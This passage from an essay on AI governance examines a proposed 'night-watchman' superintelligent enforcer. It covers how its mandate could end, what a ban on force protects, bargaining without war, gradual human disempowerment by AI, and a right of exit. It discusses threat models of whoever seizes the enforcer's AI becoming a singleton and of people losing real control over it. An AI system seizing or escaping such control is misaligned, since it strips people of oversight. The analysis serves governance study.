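2. The replacement should first do the work alone in a trial, while the enforcer watches and steps in only to prevent a catastrophe.
3. People who do not depend on the enforcer should judge the trial, and should also certify any AI successor.
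4. States must agree what happens to the enforcer's weapons, recordings and AI models. Otherwise whoever seizes them could become the next singleton, with no mandate at all.
5. States also need a fallback in case the talks about a new arrangement fail.

A commenter on Neyman's proposal notes that a negotiated exit may depend on what each party expects to happen if talks fail. If the enforcer stays, the states that like it have no reason to compromise, but if it stops, the states best prepared for a war or an AI race have the advantage. Both sides would have less to gain from delay if the enforcer instead kept only those prohibitions that nothing else had replaced.

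Neyman hopes that countries might freely form a world government, which the night watchman would allow, and that its designers would have far better AI advisers. That may be a good reason to leave the world government's constitution until later. But the founders still have to settle who will control the enforcer's force before they create the enforcer, because afterwards they may have nothing to bargain with.

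The prohibitions can end at different times. States might take back control of large data centres once they could again verify one another's, while the ban on engineered pathogens continued until vaccines and protective equipment could stop an outbreak. If no adequate defence against a danger is ever found, no expiry date for that prohibition will be safe, and people will have to choose between accepting the danger and keeping an enforcer that may be permanent.

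## Checking what the mandate leaves open

An enforcer that may be permanent is much easier to accept if people can still decide everything it doesn't prohibit. Advocates of minimal singletons usually claim that they can. This is partly true, but a ban on force also settles some questions not covered by the mandate.

### Room for many kinds of community

Nozick ends *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* by arguing that a minimal state can be inspiring as well as legitimate. He begins with a thought experiment in which you imagine a world, and anyone in it may leave and imagine another. A world is stable once none of its inhabitants can imagine another they would rather live in (Thousand Nations, *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia*, 2009). A tyrant's world would not be stable, because his subjects would leave and imagine the same world without him.

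The model assumes that people can leave a world and create a new one without difficulty or loss. Nozick's version for the real world is a framework that keeps the peace among voluntary communities and protects people's freedom to join and leave them. Nobody knows which communities suit which people, so the communities compete for members and learn from one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a discovery procedure. Some ideals would attract few people. Nozick noted in 1978 that only about 6 per cent of adult Israelis had chosen to live on a kibbutz, although the option was open to them.

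The framework excludes what Nozick called "imperialistic" utopians, who would force everyone into one kind of community, so it is not neutral between ideals. People who want a farming village can have one, but people who want the whole world to share their religion can only try to persuade everyone else.

Scott Alexander's essay in Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) imagines such a framework in more detail. A wizard reveals a chain of empty islands, and like-minded groups sail off to found communities with whatever rules they like. A common government called UniGov gradually takes on these duties:

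- its army stops communities from invading one another;
- it stops pollution that harms other communities;
- it keeps out media that a community has chosen to avoid;
- it gives anyone who wants to leave free transport;
- it regulates child-rearing and teaches every child about the other communities;
- it runs a capital that admits everyone;
- it may tax people who use one community's expensive schools and then move away.

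Alexander says that UniGov does "very very little", apart from its rules on children and taxes. In *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, unifixion reads it as having a single narrow task, protecting the right to leave. Both descriptions seem to understate the role of a government with powers over defence, pollution, media, education, migration and tax. Alexander's essay is a fantasy, not a draft charter, but each of these duties addresses a real difficulty in letting people choose among communities.

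Bostrom also thought a singleton could contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent singleton might even use evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity. An enforcer can permit variety by not interfering, but to promote variety it has to decide which differences are worth having, and its mandate is then no longer a list of prohibitions.

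### A state from which society can still steer

The philosopher William MacAskill suggests a standard for judging such arrangements in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). He defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". Society can work toward this state before settling on a final goal, much as a good education helps a teenager who has not yet chosen a career. MacAskill doesn't want to design a final utopia, because past utopias now look dystopian. He also doubts that solving urgent problems one at a time will be enough when superintelligence brings many huge ones at once.

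MacAskill lists five things that almost any society would want, whatever its aims: material abundance, scientific and technological capability, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, and a very low risk of catastrophe. A minimal enforcer could reduce war and catastrophic risk, though its bans might slow technology. It would do little to meet his other conditions, such as helping people reflect on their values and letting better arguments win over time. A minimal singleton could therefore be part of a viatopia, but other institutions would have to meet most of the conditions.

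In an interview with Wiblin, MacAskill doubted that a single powerful actor would guide the world to a near-best future. He argued that any one actor probably has mistaken moral views, and that people with total power lose the criticism from equals that might correct them. An authority that enforces only its few prohibitions avoids some of this objection because it doesn't choose the future, though it still affects which futures people can reach.

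### What a ban on force protects

A ban on force favours those who already hold what others might fight for. It would protect unjust property as well as unjust borders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the history of almost all existing holdings includes murder, plunder, enslavement or fraud. Nozick thought it might be necessary to tax groups that had gained from past injustice to roughly compensate groups that had lost. A minimal singleton has no mandate to do this, so it would defend conquered land as firmly as purchased land.

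A minimal singleton that banned invasions would also protect tyrants whom a neighbour might otherwise overthrow. In October 1978 Idi Amin's Ugandan army invaded Tanzania. Tanzania drove it out, kept advancing, and overthrew Amin in April 1979. The ban would have stopped both invasions, and Amin would have stayed in power until Ugandans removed him. A ban would probably still save many lives, because few invasions free anyone.

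Rebellion is harder to classify. A mandate that covers only wars between states would let rebels fight, but rebels often need foreign help, as the Americans needed French troops and ships at Yorktown in 1781. If the enforcer treats such help as aggression, it sides with governments against their opponents, but if it allows the help, states can fight one another through rebel armies.

The enforcer also has to know what counts as a state. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* asks what should happen if China sends police officers to Taiwan to arrest people, or if a persecuted ethnic group tries to secede. Whether these cases involve an invasion depends on which government is legitimate there. An enforcer that answers this question decides which nations exist, and no short list of prohibitions mentions that power.

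### Bargaining when war is not an option

Governments bargain with war in mind even if they never fight. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarises a 1995 argument by the political scientist James Fearon. War is wasteful, so two rational states should prefer to divide whatever is in dispute roughly in proportion to their military strength. They may still fight if they hide their true strength or cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

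Suppose two states dispute a gas field worth 100. The stronger has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is therefore worth 60 to the stronger state and 20 to the weaker one. If they share the savings from avoiding war equally, the stronger gets 70 and the weaker 30.

Now suppose an enforcer bans the war. If the field lies inside the weaker state's recognised border, the weaker state can keep all 100 points. If the field belongs to nobody and neither state may drill without the other's consent, both get nothing until they agree, and an equal split gives them 50 each. The ban has moved 70 or 20 points from the stronger state to the weaker one, depending on a property rule unrelated to preventing war. This may be fairer, but the stronger state will consider the loss when deciding whether to sign.

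The commenter who raised this problem with Neyman's proposal thinks major powers may reject any version that leaves them worse off than they expect to be without it. If the gains from peace are large enough, the powers might still find a compromise. But the founders might then have to settle at the start several hard questions that Neyman hopes to postpone.

Unclaimed resources in space are the hardest case, because there are few existing holdings to fall back on. The table shows what two countries would get under different rules if states never reached an agreement. The shares are based on 193 states, with 2025 figures for population and for GDP at market exchange rates.

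| Rule if states never agree | United States | India | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever arrives first owns it | Probably a very large share | Probably a small share | Encourages a race |
| Shares follow GDP | About 26% | About 4% | Makes present wealth permanent |
| Shares follow population | About 4% | About 18% | Rewards rapid growth, including the copying of digital minds |
| Every state gets an equal share | 0.5% | 0.5% | Rewards states that split up |
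| Nobody may settle | Nothing | Nothing | Lets one state block everyone |

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space governance and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. A temporary ban on space settlement seems the least bad rule, since ending a delay is easier than recalling thousands of probes. But the ban still favors countries that are behind in space technology over those that are ahead, and it becomes a permanent veto unless it has an expiry date and a rule for what happens afterwards.

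Banning war can make some agreements easier to reach, because a declining state no longer has to attack a rising rival now for fear of invasion later. But the threat of force helps to uphold treaties. If an upstream country stops releasing the river water it promised, its neighbour can no longer threaten to fight, and may ask the enforcer to uphold the treaty instead. Nozick's night-watchman state enforces contracts, but a minimal singleton that did the same for treaties would have to judge disputes over water, trade, fishing and debt.

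### Losing influence without a fight

Some of the worst outcomes involve no force. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply, firms that keep employing people lose to firms that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Companies can use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

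Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose people receive all income at first, and the economy then grows by 20 per cent a year while their income grows by 3 per cent. After 30 years they are 2.4 times richer, but receive about 1 per cent of all income (1.03^30 / 1.2^30). In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot meet their basic needs.

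A minimal enforcer would have no authority to intervene at any point in this process. A commenter on the night-watchman proposal thinks enforced peace might make the problem easier to solve, because states would feel less pressure to compete economically. This is plausible for industries that support armies, but private firms would still compete. Peace would also take away the bargaining power that war has often given to soldiers.

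Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios underestimate people, because they include feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise against it and sometimes reverse it, perhaps well before the most advanced AI arrives. If he is right, there is more reason to leave the matter to states and voters. However, he argues that the future has many possible branches but doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and he expects that resistance may involve serious social conflict. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that people may notice the danger and still fail to coordinate, because the pressures in each part of society reinforce the others.

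"Gradual Disempowerment" says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process it describes, so the mandate's drafters would not know what to prohibit. If they required a minimum human share of income, the singleton would have to supervise taxes and ownership in every country to enforce it. The founders could instead reserve control of the singleton for humans. That rule is much narrower, but people with 1 per cent of the world's income might control the singleton in name only.

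Mass persuasion raises a similar choice. In the Archipelago, UniGov blocks whatever a community has asked it to block, so it doesn't have to judge which persuasion is legitimate. But it does have to control the flow of information across every border. Rulers could also use this rule to keep their people ignorant of life elsewhere, which is partly why UniGov needs its compulsory class.

| Harm | If the mandate leaves it alone | Possible clause | Cost in narrowness |
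|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of human influence | States may respond, or may compete until they no longer can | A minimum human share of income | Very high: control over taxes and ownership |
| Mass persuasion | Communities must defend themselves | Block content that a community refuses | High: control over communications |
| Oppression people cannot escape | Victims depend on local reform or foreign pressure | A guaranteed right to leave | Moderate for adults, much higher if it covers children |

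The first two clauses seem to require too much of a minimal singleton. The right to leave is a better candidate because its core is fairly clear and enforcing it does not require deciding how anyone should live.

### What a right of exit requires

The simplest version forbids anyone to use force or legal penalties to keep an adult from leaving. This gives a government a reason to treat people better, because it cannot lock them in. The rule would have made a great difference in East Germany, where about 2.7 million people left between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. The government collapsed within months of Hungary opening its border with Austria in 1989, although protests at home and the loss of Soviet support also contributed.

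To enforce even this version, the enforcer would need offices that people could reach safely in every country, and a way to protect their relatives from reprisals. It would also have to judge less obvious barriers. In 1972 the Soviet Union began charging educated emigrants for the cost of their degrees, which made leaving impossible for many. UniGov's tax on people who leave after using a community's schools is meant to be fair, but a hostile government could use the same justification for a fee meant to stop people from leaving, so someone would have to set a maximum charge.

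People also need somewhere to go. In a 2021 Gallup survey, 16 per cent of adults worldwide, or almost 900 million people, said they would like to move permanently to another country. Many would never move, but a capital that admitted everyone might need to be larger than any city in history. If the enforcer instead made states accept newcomers, it would control immigration, one of the powers states guard most closely.

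A community can also make leaving nearly impossible without physically stopping anyone. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) quotes a description of traditional Romani communities whose purity rules make all outsiders unclean, since outsiders do not know the rules and so cannot obey them. Outsiders' prejudice against Roma makes life among them harder still. A member who faces expulsion has nowhere tolerable to go. The enforcer could not remove this barrier without trying to change what people believe.

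Children are the hardest group to protect, because they may not know that they could live differently. Slate Star Codex Abridged's version of the Archipelago therefore gives UniGov strict laws on child-rearing and a teacher in every community. Many parents would consider this the most intrusive thing a government could do. Without it, though, a community could raise children who never think of leaving, and the right to leave would mainly help the people who need it least.

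Exit is also an unfair remedy, as Alexander concedes, because the victims must give up their homes while the oppressors stay. Moving away doesn't let anyone escape the enforcer itself. To address this, another commenter on the night-watchman proposal suggests giving several watchmen separate territories so that people could choose between them. That would help against a bad watchman, but a pathogen released in a careless watchman's territory would still reach everyone.

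A right of exit, like a ban on genocide, would be a moral exception to the rule that only global harms belong on the list. The best compromise is probably to protect adults who want to leave from force and legal penalties, and to have a group of states promise in advance to admit a fixed number of people. Transport, education and family pressure could then stay outside the mandate, and states and charities could deal with them.

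### Questions for judging a mandate

A mandate preserves options if later generations could still choose differently at a tolerable cost. It only postpones a choice if the founders leave a question open on paper while the delay steadily favours one answer. These questions help to tell the two apart:

1. What does each side get if a dispute never ends? If the text doesn't say, the side in possession will usually win, and the founders have made that choice whether they meant to or not.
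2. Which governments would be most likely to fall to an invasion or a foreign-backed revolt without the enforcer? The mandate protects them, so someone should check whether their citizens have another way to remove them.
3. Who gains from each year of delay? A postponed decision needs a date, a procedure and a rule for the meantime that people can reverse.
4. Could very different futures come about without an amendment? Drafters might try a democratic world federation, thousands of separate communities, and a world that gives up advanced AI. If the mandate blocks one of them, they should be able to name the catastrophe that this prevents.
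5. Would people still control the enforcer if they had lost most of their economic power? If control depends on money or expertise that they may no longer have, the right to amend the mandate could become worthless without anyone repealing it.
6. Can someone who is badly treated leave, and has any state already agreed to admit them?
7. What new powers does each extra clause require? If a right of exit leads to rules on schools, taxes and immigration, the drafters should count those powers as part of the mandate.
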